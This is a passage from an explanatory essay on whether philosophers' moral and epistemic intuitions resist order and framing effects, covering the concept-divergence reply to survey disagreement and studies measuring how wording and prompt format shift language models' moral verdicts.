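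Taken together, the five framings affected both groups. The average effect was larger for laypeople, but not significantly so. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post about the published version, Horvath and Wiegmann report that Prospect was the only framing with a significant effect on the philosophers by the usual standard. By a more lenient standard, Accounting and Decoy also affected them. Laypeople were also significantly affected by Focus, which had no significant effect on the philosophers.

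A nonsignificant effect is weak evidence of immunity, so comparing the two groups directly is more useful. Wiegmann and Horvath found that the philosophers were significantly less affected by Focus and by Prospect. When Schwitzgebel asked in the comments about the number of tests, Wiegmann replied that the philosophers' advantage on Prospect would remain significant after correcting for it, but their advantage on Focus would not. He still expected the Focus result to replicate.

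The advantage on Prospect conflicts with the 2015 study, in which philosophers were at least as susceptible to the "save" and "die" wordings as other people. Schwitzgebel wondered whether chance or some difference between the studies was responsible. One difference is that the 2015 study compared philosophers with academics who had graduate degrees, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with laypeople, so general education might explain some of the philosophers' advantage. A study that gave the same cases to philosophers, other academics and laypeople could test this.

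Another reader of the post suggested that the "kill" wording might make people think Carl intends to kill the fisherman. Horvath answered that nothing in the case supports this, and that if laypeople read it that way, philosophers still have an advantage because they understand the case better. Reading cases better would be a useful advantage, but it gives no evidence that philosophers understand wrongness more fully, as the concept-based version of the defense requires.

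Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer had already found in a separate study that irrelevant options can influence philosophers' moral judgments. If pushing the man is wrong when the only alternative is to do nothing, it should not become right because someone adds a third option that is no better than either. An added option can sometimes give a reader new information, but it should not change how two acts compare if their consequences stay the same.

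The evidence that philosophers' judgments depend on who is acting is weaker. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich reported that philosophers and other people both judge a case differently depending on whether they or someone else would have to act, but the two groups shifted in opposite directions. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect in either group, in line with another failed replication, and conclude that the effect probably does not exist. Another report found that the smell of a cleaning product influenced philosophers' moral judgments, but the two groups again shifted in opposite directions, and similar findings about smells have mostly failed to replicate. Neither result should be given much weight as evidence against philosophers.

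### Personality and expertise about free will

Factors other than order and wording also influence philosophers' verdicts. In a 2011 study, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz asked whether personality still affects judgments about free will when people know the subject well. They measured knowledge in a German sample with ten true-or-false statements about the free will debate, rather than by academic degrees. People who scored higher were more inclined to say that free will is impossible in a deterministic universe. But people with warmer personalities were more inclined to say that it is possible, even after the researchers controlled for knowledge.

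Warmth explained only about 5% of the variation in answers, so it poorly predicts any one person's verdict. The test measures knowledge of philosophers and their terminology, which may differ from a full understanding of freedom. Still, if knowledge of the debate made people immune to such influences, the link between warmth and answers should have been weaker among those who scored higher on the test. The researchers found no reliable sign of this.

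### A piecemeal defense

Horvath and Wiegmann think that philosophers may be able to defend their intuitions one influence at a time. Enough experiments might show, for example, that the simple "save" and "kill" wordings do not sway ethicists in certain kinds of case. But philosophers could not have predicted without experiments which framings would affect them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their own results, and still doubt that the order of trolley cases would change the mind of a philosopher such as Judith Jarvis Thomson. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical Expertise under the Microscope*, are more optimistic, and argue that existing experiments support one version of the defense.

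This kind of defense loses much of the original's appeal. Ludwig and Williamson wanted to explain why philosophers need not worry about surveys of other people. If philosophers have to show by experiment that they resist each influence, they depend on the research that the defense was supposed to let them set aside. Resisting one influence also would not show that their verdicts are true, since those verdicts might all be wrong in the same way.

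### Expertise in argument, in cases and in groups

Philosophers may be experts at something other than judging cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research finding that philosophers do better than other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Another study, which included only five philosophy graduate students, found that they evaluated arguments and evidence better than comparison groups such as schoolteachers. These results do not show that philosophical training caused the difference, because reflective people may be more likely to choose philosophy.

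Someone skilled in argument can expose a hidden assumption or show that two verdicts conflict. But the skill does not supply the verdicts, and it may make her especially good at defending one she reached because of the order in which she read the cases. The 2012 finding about principles would have been an example of this if it had replicated.

Philosophers are also good at constructing cases. Replacing the push with a trap door separates the wrongness of using a person from the unpleasantness of shoving him. Someone can design such a comparison well without being the best judge of the result, just as someone can design a good taste test without having the best palate. If philosophers' expertise lies in constructing cases, they have a reason to collect other people's verdicts as well as their own.

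In *Forming Impressions*, Elijah Chudnoff holds that much of philosophy consists of philosophers talking one another into what they consider better intuitions. He thinks reasoning can change how a case seems to us, as well as what we conclude about it. This is close to Bealer's view of philosophy as a collective effort, and it can work without anyone being an expert on wrongness. The experiments described here tested individuals who answered alone, so they provide little evidence about what discussion can achieve.

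But a whole profession can meet the cases in the same order. Many moral philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley in Loop, where the one person's body stops it. In a 2008 article that he quotes in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Michael Otsuka suggests that they may think so because Thomson introduced Loop alongside the ordinary Switch case. When he showed students a case like Push first and then a looping one, most of those who gave an opinion said that killing the one person was impermissible in both. This was a show of hands in a lecture, so it is only suggestive. In a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the authors' views.

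Williamson now puts more emphasis on error. In *Heuristics* (Williamson 2023), he compares false counterexamples to fool's gold and says anyone who trusts first impressions can be taken in by either. He thinks apparent counterexamples need checking. This is compatible with his earlier defense of trained judgment, but it makes the reliability of philosophy depend more on how philosophers check their verdicts.

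A reader suggested to Schwitzgebel that one check would be to tell philosophers about the order effect and let them reconsider. He did not know whether they would correct for the order or try harder to be consistent with their first answer, which would make the effect larger. He added that even if their verdicts became stable, those verdicts might be wrong.

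## Whether people who disagree have different concepts

A defender of intuitions can also deny that the people in the surveys disagree. Suppose two groups use "knows" for slightly different things. If one group says that Bob knows what kind of car Jill drives and the other says that he doesn't, both can be right, and their answers give no reason to think either group unreliable. Ernest Sosa, a leading defender of intuitions, used this concept-divergence reply against the 2001 survey on knowledge, and Frank Jackson and Alvin Goldman hold views about concepts that support versions of it.

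Sosa needs some reply of this kind. In a passage that Stich quotes with approval in *Replies to Critics*, Sosa imagines a group in which half affirm a claim and half deny it, all relying only on their understanding of it. Half of them must be wrong, and the other half's claim to competence looks doubtful unless they can explain why so many people made a mistake. If the two halves are judging different claims, however, there is no error to explain.

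### From "multigon" to "knows"

The reply follows naturally from Bealer's account. Suppose that two women use the word "multigon", one for any closed, straight-sided plane figure and the other only for those with five or more sides. Asked whether a triangle could be a multigon, the first says yes and the second says no. A survey would record an even split, and anyone who thought the word had a single meaning would infer that half the answers were wrong. In fact, both women are right. The general argument runs:

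1. Two people each fully understand the concept that they express with a certain word, and both are in good enough cognitive conditions.
2. One reaches the stable verdict that the word applies to a case, and the other reaches the stable verdict that it does not.
3. On Bealer's account, each verdict is true of the concept that the person has.
4. A single concept cannot both apply and not apply to the same case.
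5. Therefore, the two people have different concepts.

No survey has established the first two premises. Without them, people may reach opposite verdicts because someone misunderstands a concept they share. A patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, for example, disagrees with his doctor about arthritis and is wrong. A defender who uses the concept-divergence reply must therefore give some reason to think that a dispute about "knows" is like the one about "multigon" rather than the one about "arthritis".

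### Three versions of the reply

Sosa, quoted in Ichikawa's *Virtue, Intuition, and Philosophical Methodology* (2011), suggests that East Asians may use "knowledge" for a status that requires something communal, such as a community's approval, while Westerners use it for a status that does not. If so, an East Asian who denies that someone knows something is saying that the communal element is missing, and a Westerner who says the person does know it need not disagree.

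This suggestion fits only part of the data. An extra requirement would make East Asians less willing than Westerners to attribute knowledge, as they were in the Truetemp case. In the Buick case they were more willing, so Sosa would need a second difference in meaning that had the opposite effect. Most Westerners also denied knowledge in the Truetemp case, though on Sosa's suggestion their concept lacks the requirement that was supposed to explain the denial.

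Jackson's version is more general. According to Stich, Jackson held in 1998 that if two people have different intuitions about a Gettier case, and neither is confused about the details of the example, they have different concepts of knowledge. In a later article, *On Gettier Holdouts*, Jackson argues that there is no single correct way to react to evidence that many people count Gettier cases as knowledge.

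In *Philosophical theory and intuitional evidence*, Goldman (2002) treats a person's intuition about a case as evidence about the content of her own concept, which he takes to be a psychological structure. If two people's intuitions differ, each intuition may still be good evidence about its owner's concept. In *Philosophical intuitions*, Goldman supports this view by observing that philosophers give imaginary examples the same weight as real ones. That would be odd if they were studying a natural phenomenon, since a chemist learns little about gold from imaginary samples.

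But "Bob doesn't know" seems to be about Bob, not the speaker's mind. Cumby (2015), in *Concepts, Cases, and Compellingness*, describes a trade-off. Philosophers who take intuitions to be about concepts in the head can easily explain why intuitions are a reliable guide to those concepts, but have trouble explaining what makes the intuitions true. Those who take intuitions to be about knowledge itself have the opposite problem. Bealer wants to explain both, since he holds that a person who fully understands a concept can learn from her intuitions about the property it stands for. Stich accepts intuitions as evidence about people's concepts, but objects to using them as evidence about what knowledge is or how people ought to form their beliefs. Goldman's version of the reply does not defend that use.

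### Stich's objection: why care about our concept?

If differences in intuition show differences in concepts, there may be many concepts of knowledge. Stich, Shaun Nichols and Jonathan Weinberg suggest in a joint paper that concepts would then differ between ethnic groups, between social classes, and between people with and without philosophical training. Jackson's criterion could divide people much further. Ten cases with a yes-or-no verdict on each allow 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sets of answers, and any two people whose answers differ would have different concepts unless one of them had misunderstood a case.

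Philosophers have also made large claims about knowledge. Plato called wisdom and knowledge the highest of human things, and John Hawthorne says that people should assert something only if they know it. If people have different concepts of knowledge, it is unclear which one these claims are about. For example, if Ann asserts something that she knows in one sense but not in another, we can't say whether she has broken Hawthorne's rule. A philosopher could stipulate that "knowledge" means whatever well-off, white Western men with philosophical training mean by it, but Stich asks why anyone should prefer their concept to the others.

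Sosa thinks we can value both the state that we call knowledge and the state that another community calls knowledge, without having to choose between them. Someone can likewise value owning both river banks and money banks, and a person who rates cars by economy doesn't disagree with one who rates them by speed. Ichikawa thinks this answer is wholly correct, although he rejects Sosa's claim that the surveys reveal a difference in meaning.

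Stich replies that a buyer with limited money may have to choose between the two banks, and that rules about belief can force a choice even without scarcity. He says that if we ought to believe something when it counts as knowledge, then we ought to hold some beliefs on one reading of "knowledge" but not on the other.

That is not yet a contradiction, because a person could follow both versions of this rule by believing whatever counts as knowledge in either sense, and both versions of Hawthorne's rule by asserting only what she knows in both senses. The rules conflict when one requires a belief that the other forbids. Even then, they contradict each other only if "ought" means the same in both. If it does, the two groups disagree about what people ought to believe, and the concept-divergence reply has only moved their disagreement from "knowledge" to "ought". If it doesn't, the rules are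 consistent, but a person who knows about both still has to decide what to believe, and Sosa hasn't explained how she should.

She might compare the concepts by how useful they are. Eklund thinks it would be rather miraculous if our actual concept of knowledge were the best one for our theoretical purposes, given that our everyday concept of weight is not the best one for physics. He suggests that philosophers should look for better concepts instead of only describing the ones they have. This gives Stich an answer but limits the method of cases, because our intuitions are evidence about our present concept and cannot by themselves show that it is worth keeping.

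Jackson has a similar problem. He says that a philosopher who announces his own meaning for "free action" can easily prove that free actions exist, but few people will listen, because the interesting question is about free action as people ordinarily conceive it. His project therefore depends on widely shared concepts, but his criterion for when concepts differ makes shared concepts rarer. He thinks students' reactions to Gettier cases in class give philosophers some evidence that concepts are shared. Stich calls this a textbook example of biased polling, since the students have chosen philosophy at elite universities and answer in public, in front of a teacher who expects a particular result.

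### Explaining away too much

On Jackson's criterion, no study could show that people's intuitions about knowledge conflict, because any apparent conflict between people who understood the case would mean that they had different concepts. Stich points out that Sosa cannot accept this, since Sosa grants that surveys could in principle reveal real disagreement. Bealer has a different reason to reject the criterion. The arthritis patient may understand every detail of a described case and still judge it differently from his doctor. On Jackson's criterion, he would then have a different concept from his doctor's, and his judgment would be true.

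Other philosophers require much more before they say that two people have different concepts. Stich gives the example of Jerry Fodor, who holds that two people can pay attention to quite different things when deciding whether to say "knows" and still have the same concept. Stich therefore asks Sosa to say which theory of concepts he accepts, so that researchers know what to test for.

Sosa answers that people can recognize a verbal dispute without any such theory, as in a story William James tells about a camping trip. A man runs around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to the opposite side, so he never sees it. James's companions argued about whether the man goes around the squirrel. James pointed out that he does if "going around" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, and doesn't if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its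 left. Once the campers saw the distinction, they had no reason to go on arguing.

Ichikawa agrees that no theory is needed, but thinks the result counts against Sosa. When two people mean the same thing by a word, one can use it to report what the other said. If a British speaker asks for a biscuit, an American may misreport him by saying that he asked for a biscuit. A student of East Asian descent might ask a classmate, "Do you know what time it is?" If Sosa were right that people of East Asian and Western descent mean different things by "knows", a teacher of Western descent would be mistaken to report that the student had asked whether her classmate knew the time. Ichikawa finds this incredible, and says Sosa has shown only that the two groups might mean different things.

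The intuitions that the reply was meant to explain have also turned out to be "surprisingly stable" across groups, to quote the title of a paper by Knobe. The Gödel case is one of the exceptions, and the reply is more plausible there than for "knows". If everyone in a community uses a name for whoever fits a certain description, it is hard to see how they could all be wrong about whom it refers to. Egler cites evidence that people use both descriptivist and causal-historical strategies, depending on the term.

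Even so, a difference in meaning between cultures would remove only part of the error. The table is based on the pooled results for the original Gödel cases, with the two groups weighted equally.

| Assumption about the right answer | Western error | East Asian error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-historical for both groups | 45% | 64% | 54.5% |
| Descriptivist for both groups | 55% | 36% | 45.5% |
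| Causal-historical for Westerners, descriptivist for East Asians | 45% | 36% | 40.5% |

The last row is the best case for the reply because it counts each group's majority answer as right. The average error falls by 5 or 14 percentage points, but about 40% of the answers are still wrong. To remove the remaining error, a defender of the reply would have to divide each culture into people who mean different things by the same name, and her only evidence for the division would be the answers she wanted to explain.

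### Order and wording

The reply that people who disagree have different concepts is implausible for order and framing effects. If it applied to them, a person who gives different verdicts on the "save" and "kill" versions of Switch would have to replace one concept of wrongness with another within about a minute.

Sosa allows that the meaning of "knowledge" may vary with context. Someone can call a child "tall" when comparing her with her classmates and "not tall" when comparing her with basketball players, without changing their mind. Some epistemologists think "knows" is similar. In Egler's chickpea example, a cautious person might agree that Stefano knows what is in the tin, then deny it after thinking of spies, because that thought has raised the standard for counting as knowing.

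It is harder to say what standard the words "save" and "kill" could change. Also, once someone explains the two standards for "tall", nobody thinks the verdicts conflict. But readers who see that two descriptions of Switch concern the same act usually think opposite verdicts on it are inconsistent, and they would have no reason to think so if "wrong" had changed its meaning.

### Moral Twin Earth

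If different intuitions always meant different concepts, moral disagreement would largely disappear. Stich imagines a man from the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people, who judges it permissible to kill men from other tribes and enslave their children. On Jackson's criterion, Stich and this man have different concepts of permissibility unless one of them is confused. Stich thinks something has gone very wrong if we conclude that their views don't conflict, and even more wrong if we wonder whether we should learn to value what the other man calls permissible.

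Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a more careful example in the early 1990s, against Richard Boyd's theory that a moral word, like "water", refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of it. They suppose that our use of "right" is regulated by a property that a consequentialist theory describes, roughly, having the best results. Moral Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours. Its inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to judge one another. But they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily, and the property that regulates their use of "right" is described by a theory of duties.

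On Boyd's theory, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets, so a visitor from Earth who called a useful lie right and a local who called it wrong could both be speaking truly. Horgan and Timmons think we would say instead that they disagree about whether the lie is right. Travelers who learned that the lakes on the original Twin Earth contain XYZ would stop arguing about whether to call the liquid "water", but learning what regulates the local use of "right" would not end an argument about whether to lie.

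Eklund says much the same about an imagined community that approves of pushing the man off the footbridge, and adds that his verdict would not change if its members differed from us about general moral principles. He finds "knows" harder to classify because it resembles "water" in some ways, but calling something knowledge also commends it. He acknowledges that on Jackson's theory of ethics, moral words would also work like "water".

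Horgan and Timmons's example is also a difficulty for Bealer. Suppose that both communities kept reflecting in ever better conditions and never agreed. Bealer would have to say either that they had different concepts or that at least one of them did not fully understand its own concept. If Horgan and Timmons are right, the communities do not have different concepts. But it is hard to defend the claim that one of them lacks full understanding, because they seem to use the word equally competently and the only relevant difference between them is their temperament. Bealer can avoid the problem by denying that such permanent disagreement is possible and predicting that better conditions would remove the influence of guilt and sympathy, but nobody has shown whether they would.

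### Realist answers and moral fixed points

Moral realists, who think there are moral facts, have answered Horgan and Timmons in several ways. Janice Dowell argues that competence with our own words gives us no special insight into what words mean in an imaginary language, so our intuition about Moral Twin Earth is not good evidence. Her worry is reasonable, but it also makes it harder to rely on intuitions about what "water" refers to on the original Twin Earth.

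David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people can disagree even when they mean different things by the same word. Two speakers may each say something true while disputing how a word should be used, and that dispute matters when the word guides action. The visitor and the local could then both be right about the lie and still disagree. Both sets of intuitions would still be reliable, but Stich's objection would return, because people could no longer learn from true intuitions whether to lie.

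Other realists, such as Ralph Wedgwood, hold that moral words get their meaning from their role in deciding what to do. If "wrong" has the same role on both planets, it refers to the same property on both, and one community is mistaken. This view explains the disagreement well, but its defenders can't reply that people who disagree use basic moral words to express different concepts.

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau proposed in 2014 that moral concepts themselves guarantee the truth of some substantive moral claims, which they call moral fixed points. Two examples are that there is something wrong with slaughtering other people for recreation and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy. These claims are meant to hold for beings like us in worlds like ours. On their view, a system of rules that left out too many of them would not be a morality.

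On this proposal, people who disagree can have different moral concepts, but only in extreme cases. People who saw nothing against recreational slaughter might be talking about something other than wrongness. Those who agree on the fixed points can share a moral concept and still disagree about much else. The proposal would also give Bealer a set of moral claims that anyone who fully understands them should find true.

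A critic can object that error theorists, who believe that nothing is really right or wrong, deny the fixed points and yet seem to understand moral words. One answer draws on an example of Eklund's, in which he imagines people who say that there could be married bachelors, but only because a theoretical argument has persuaded them. Their immediate reaction is the same as ours, so we might well conclude that they mean what we do by "bachelor". Error theorists may likewise feel that recreational slaughter is wrong but reject that judgment because of a theory.

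However, the fixed points do not help much with the cases in the experiments. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau claim only that certain features always count against an act, not that they always outweigh everything else. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge can agree that killing him counts heavily against pushing him. People who give opposite verdicts on Push may accept all the same fixed points, so their disagreement is no reason to think they have different concepts.

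### Telling different concepts from a shared mistake

Researchers could begin by making sure people are judging the same situation. Stich agrees with Sosa that participants in the 2001 survey may have made different assumptions about how far to trust zoos or how likely an American car owner is to buy another American car. Sosa also thinks the results might have changed if people had been able to answer that the story didn't say enough. If people still disagree once the case is clear, they could have different concepts, or some of them could be mistaken about a concept they share.

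David Chalmers has proposed testing whether a dispute is only about a word by forbidding the word and seeing whether the two sides can find anything else to disagree about. James's campers could find nothing else. If people disagree about whether Paul knows that his wife is in a hospital, but agree about whether his belief is true, whether he has good reasons for it, whether he is right only by luck, and whether others should rely on his word, their dispute may be only about "knows". The test is less conclusive for "wrong". People who stop using that word will probably still argue about what one ought to do or has most reason to do. That is some evidence of a real disagreement, but people may also mean different things by "ought" and "reason", and there may be no more basic words to check with.

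Translation provides another kind of evidence. Hannon reports in *Knowledge, Concept of* that linguists have identified "know" as one of the very few words that allegedly have an equivalent in every human language. This makes large differences in meaning between cultures less likely, but translators could easily miss a small difference that affects only Gettier cases. A finer test would be to question bilingual people in both their languages. If the words for "know" express slightly different concepts, the same person should tend to give different verdicts depending on the language of the question.

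The inferences people draw from a word may be better evidence of whether they share a concept than the cases they apply it to. Two communities might demand different amounts of evidence before saying that someone knows something, yet both conclude from "she knows" that she can stop checking and that others can rely on her. They would then appear to share a concept and disagree about when it applies. Similarly, people who infer from "that was wrong" that the person should feel guilty, apologize and not do it again probably share much of our concept of wrongness, even if they call different acts wrong. Philosophers who think that verdicts about cases fix the concept will reject this test.

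Finally, researchers could tell people that others have given the opposite answer and see how they respond. The arthritis patient will normally admit that he was wrong about his thigh when his doctor corrects him, but the two women who use "multigon" would say that they had been talking about different shapes. Cumby notes that many epistemologists who defined knowledge as justified true belief found Gettier's cases compelling and gave up or revised the definition. They thought they had been mistaken about something that they and Gettier were both trying to describe, and did not say that the definition was correct for their own concept and that Gettier had a different one.

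Willingness to retract is weaker evidence of a shared concept when the other person has more status, since people may adopt an expert's concept out of deference. Argument can also change concepts as well as correct mistakes. Eklund describes someone who thinks people survive teleportation but may change her mind when she considers a machine that produces two copies of the traveler. She may have discovered what she meant by survival all along, or she may have started to mean something slightly different. To find out, researchers would have to ask her whether her earlier answer was false and check whether her earlier inferences about survival support what she says.

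## How wording and prompt format change the moral verdicts of language models

Researchers who study people usually have to compare groups to estimate how many would have changed their verdict if a case had been worded differently. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries nothing over from one session to the next, so researchers can give the same model both versions of a case, thousands of times if needed, and count the changes. They have found that small edits to the story change few verdicts, while changes to the question or the form of the answer can change many. These effects vary greatly in size between models.

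### Random sampling and effects of presentation

A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Unless the temperature is very low, the same prompt can produce "wrong" on one run and "not wrong" on the next.

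A verdict that changes after rewording might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Suppose a model answers "wrong" with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another. If we take one answer to each, they differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). When *p* and *q* are both 0.9, the answers differ 18% of the time, even though the wording has no effect. When *q* drops to 0.6, they differ 42% of the time. A flip rate (the share of cases in which the verdict changes with the presentation) therefore means little until we know the model's self-disagreement, the share in which the verdict changes when the identical prompt is repeated.

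Repeating the prompt is one way to measure this. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by reading the probabilities of the possible tokens before the software draws one. This works only when a single token can express the answer and the model answers without reasoning first. Some companies, including Anthropic, don't provide these probabilities.

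A model's answers can also shift because the company that runs it has changed something. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the same question about the trolley problem 1,000 times on March 5, 2026, and 100 times nine days later. The share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%, far more than chance would normally produce in samples of that size. The model version was the same on both days, and Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had altered its safety filters. A researcher who tests one wording this week and another next week could mistake such a shift for a framing effect.

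### Everyday dilemmas told in different ways

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the largest experiment on retold stories, reported in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts from early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask "Am I the asshole?" Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in up to 11 ways. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or whether they needed more information. The researchers took each model's majority answer over three runs of the original post as its usual verdict.

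Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Changes of point of view retold the story in the third person or removed the forum's jargon. Persuasion edits added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The researchers also left some stories unchanged and varied only the prompt format. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system message (a separate field for general instructions), or gave the model the story with no instructions.

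| Model | Self-disagreement | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
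| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% for surface edits as mostly noise, since it lies within the 4% to 13% range of self-disagreement. But the two figures count different things. Self-disagreement here is the share of stories on which three runs did not all agree, whereas the flip rate counts single verdicts that depart from the majority of those runs. Suppose a model wavers between two verdicts and gives one of them with probability *p*. Three runs fail to agree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). A fourth run departs from their majority with probability *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + 4*p*(1 − *p*)], which is only a third to two-thirds as large. The noise to set against 7.5% is therefore roughly 3% to 6%, and for GPT-4.1 it is 1% to 3%. Surface edits probably do change some verdicts, except perhaps DeepSeek's.

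The 24.3% for point of view is well above either estimate of the noise, but these edits may have changed something morally relevant. The version without jargon kept the first person but ended with "Am I at fault?", and it changed 21.3% of verdicts. Someone can be at fault for a small lapse without being an asshole, so a model could answer the two questions differently without contradicting itself. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3%. It turns the narrator from the person asking for advice into a stranger, which should not affect who was at fault but may affect how politely the model phrases its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly alter how a reader understands the characters' intentions.

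Persuasion edits add information, so some of the resulting changes in verdict may be reasonable. A report that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" was supposed to help the narrator but also raised that share, by 1.9 points, so the models were not simply siding with the user.

Changes of format appear to matter most, but the researchers tested them on a different mix of stories. They chose equal numbers of stories for each of the four main verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The sample therefore had a larger share of less stable verdicts, which inflates the figures in the last three columns of the table relative to the others.

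In the larger sample of 1,200 original and altered stories, only 35.7% of verdicts matched across three formats. That count evidently includes the format with no instructions, because about 65% of verdicts on unaltered stories stayed the same across the three formats that required a verdict. Without instructions, the models often gave sympathetic advice and blamed nobody, which does not necessarily mean that their judgments about who deserved blame had changed. The researchers had to use another model to sort this advice into verdicts, and two human readers agreed on the category only 66% of the time.

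Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were not clearly more consistent. On the same 1,200 stories, o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B had flip rates between 17% and 23%. Nobody tested people on the altered stories, so this experiment can't show whether they would have been more consistent.

### "No" to both questions

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) provide the best direct comparison with people in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. In their first study, they gave models 22 dilemmas that a representative sample of 285 Americans also answered. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that pitted self-interest against the common good. When a dilemma pitted costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning that they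 usually endorsed doing nothing over acting.

In their second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues varied whether "yes" meant acting or not acting. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 tended to say "no" whichever act that implied, while people and GPT-4o did not. This bias is harder to defend than a preference for inaction, which is not necessarily a mistake. 404 Media, which reported the research, illustrates it with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Someone who would leave the call should say "yes" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" According to PsyPost, the researchers found both biases again with more everyday dilemmas.

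Language models also tend to answer "no" to questions that aren't moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks, and found instead that they favor "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. In English, they gave answers equivalent to "no" between 31% and 203% more often, depending on the model, when asked a yes-or-no question than when asked one with neutral options labeled A and B.

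Labels can have a similar effect. In a 2024 study, Kazuhiro Takemoto asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and concluded that the models' preferences largely resembled people's. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated this with Llama 2 7B and got nearly identical results. When they then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's apparent preferences often reversed.

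Oh and Demberg also found that the original scenarios did not distribute the victims' characteristics evenly between the two labels. If sparing the young appears as "Case 1" 70% of the time, for example, a model that always picks "Case 1" will seem to favor the young. When they balanced the scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several characteristics. The models did much better on scenarios without a dilemma, answering accurately across the different prompts, so the instability does not extend to every moral question. All the models tested were fairly old.

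### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

A model that says "no" to both versions of a question may favor the word "no", the option that comes last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. The experiment collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, most of them tested at several reasoning settings.

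Huang asked whether the model approved of an act and whether it opposed the act, listing "yes" first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half. For each order, the bias toward a word can range from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 when "yes" came first, and the published components imply that it was about −0.49 when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, is the bias toward the word "no" itself. Half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of position, which here favored the last option.

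Testing the third possibility requires neutral labels, because "yes" always expresses an affirmative verdict. Huang therefore had the models answer with letters, digits or symbols and varied what each one stood for. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had looked almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test, at −0.08, but with the letters A and B it showed a bias of +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. An opposite bias toward the word "no" could have hidden this in the yes-or-no format.

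The bias toward "no" that Cheung and colleagues reported is therefore not a general feature of newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 was biased toward the word "yes", and every model showed at least one bias at every reasoning setting. More reasoning reduced some of the biases. GPT-5.6-Luna's bias toward affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22, and Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at maximum reasoning. These models are among the newest tested this way, but none of the experiments in this section included GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4.

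A low bias can mean either that a model resists the wording or that the dilemmas were easy for it. Huang represents this with a formula. Let θ be the model's underlying stance on a dilemma, from −1 to 1, measured with rating scales. Let *m* be how far the wording pushes it, and *s* how gradually its answers shift from one side to the other. The probability of endorsing the act is then

σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)),

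with a plus sign for one wording and a minus sign for the other. Let *m* and *s* both be 0.2. If the model is evenly balanced (θ = 0), the wording moves the probability from 27% to 73%. If it strongly favors the act (θ = 0.8), the same push moves it only from 95% to 99%. A researcher who used only clear-cut cases would find this model very stable.

Huang also asked most of the models to state a decision in their own words, and had two other models classify the answers. Both classified the answer as a clear decision in 97.5% of cases, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. Each model's decisions broadly matched its stance as measured with rating scales (median correlation 0.87). Verdicts appeared much less stable in the Reddit experiment, where the flip rate was 55%, but the models there received only the post, with no instructions to give a verdict, whereas Huang described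 two courses of action and asked for a decision. Free-text verdicts can be stable if the prompt asks for a clear choice. Huang displayed people's choices on the original dilemmas for context but did not ask anyone the reworded questions.

### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

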